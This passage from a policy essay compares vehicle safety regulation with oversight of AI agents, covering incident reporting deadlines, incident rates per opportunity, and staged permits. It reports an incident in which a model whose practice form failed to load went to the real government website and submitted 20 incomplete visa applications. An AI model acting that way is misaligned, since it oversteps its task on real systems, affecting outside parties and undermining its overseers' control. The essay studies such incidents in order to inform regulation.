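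One of Anthropic's incidents would be a useful test of such definitions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody processed them, so the incident probably falls outside both laws, but it seems to fit the agencies' definition. The White House's AI task force has since told developers to disclose incidents immediately, although officials were still designing the process in October.

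Vehicle-style reporting deadlines can apply to AI agents almost unchanged, since both laws already set comparable ones, but they work only if developers look for incidents. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Under a 15-day limit that starts at discovery, a developer can't miss the deadline for incidents it never finds, so the law should also require regular searches of developers' records. Carmakers have less need to search for collisions, because the other driver usually notices them.

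The denominator of an incident rate needs the most change for AI agents, because hours and kilometres mean little for software. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. The four incidents across all 481 million transcripts it searched give a rate of one in 120 million. That rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of those runs gave no opportunity for such an incident. The rate per run with possible internet access is closer to what a regulator needs, for the same reason that engineers estimate crashes per cut-in as well as per hour. Developers should report incidents per opportunity, such as per run with internet access or per payment the agent could make, and state how they searched.

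### Too slow or too narrow

One objection to copying vehicle approval is that AI models change too fast for it. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had published its safety findings on Mythos 5.2. The UN's vehicle forum expects final drafts of its next amendments by January 2029. If every new model needed an assessment as long as Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI, developers would often have a successor ready before approval came.

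This is a good argument against fixed tests written into law, but a weaker one against safety cases, which the vehicle forum chose partly because nobody could write a test for every situation. A regulator could review the developer's processes once, require the most important tests on every version, and save long assessments for models that are much more capable or have new kinds of access. Some delay would remain, but a delay of weeks seems reasonable for a model that might attack outside systems.

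The other objection is that approval before sale would be too narrow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Many of these risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not examine.

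That objection applies to EU-style type approval, but California already issues permits for automated vehicles in stages. A similar system for AI could require permission before a large training run, before staff use the model with access to real systems, and before release. OpenAI's internal reviews already follow roughly these stages, so the main change would be that someone outside the company could refuse permission.

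Staged permits would still not give a general-purpose model an operational design domain, because its developer cannot list everything customers will use it for. OpenAI proposes that national rules depend on a model's capabilities instead. Capabilities are a reasonable basis for deciding how strictly to control training and internal use, but they do not determine whether a particular refund agent is safe. The company that deploys the agent would have to show separately that it is safe with the tools and for the tasks the company has chosen.
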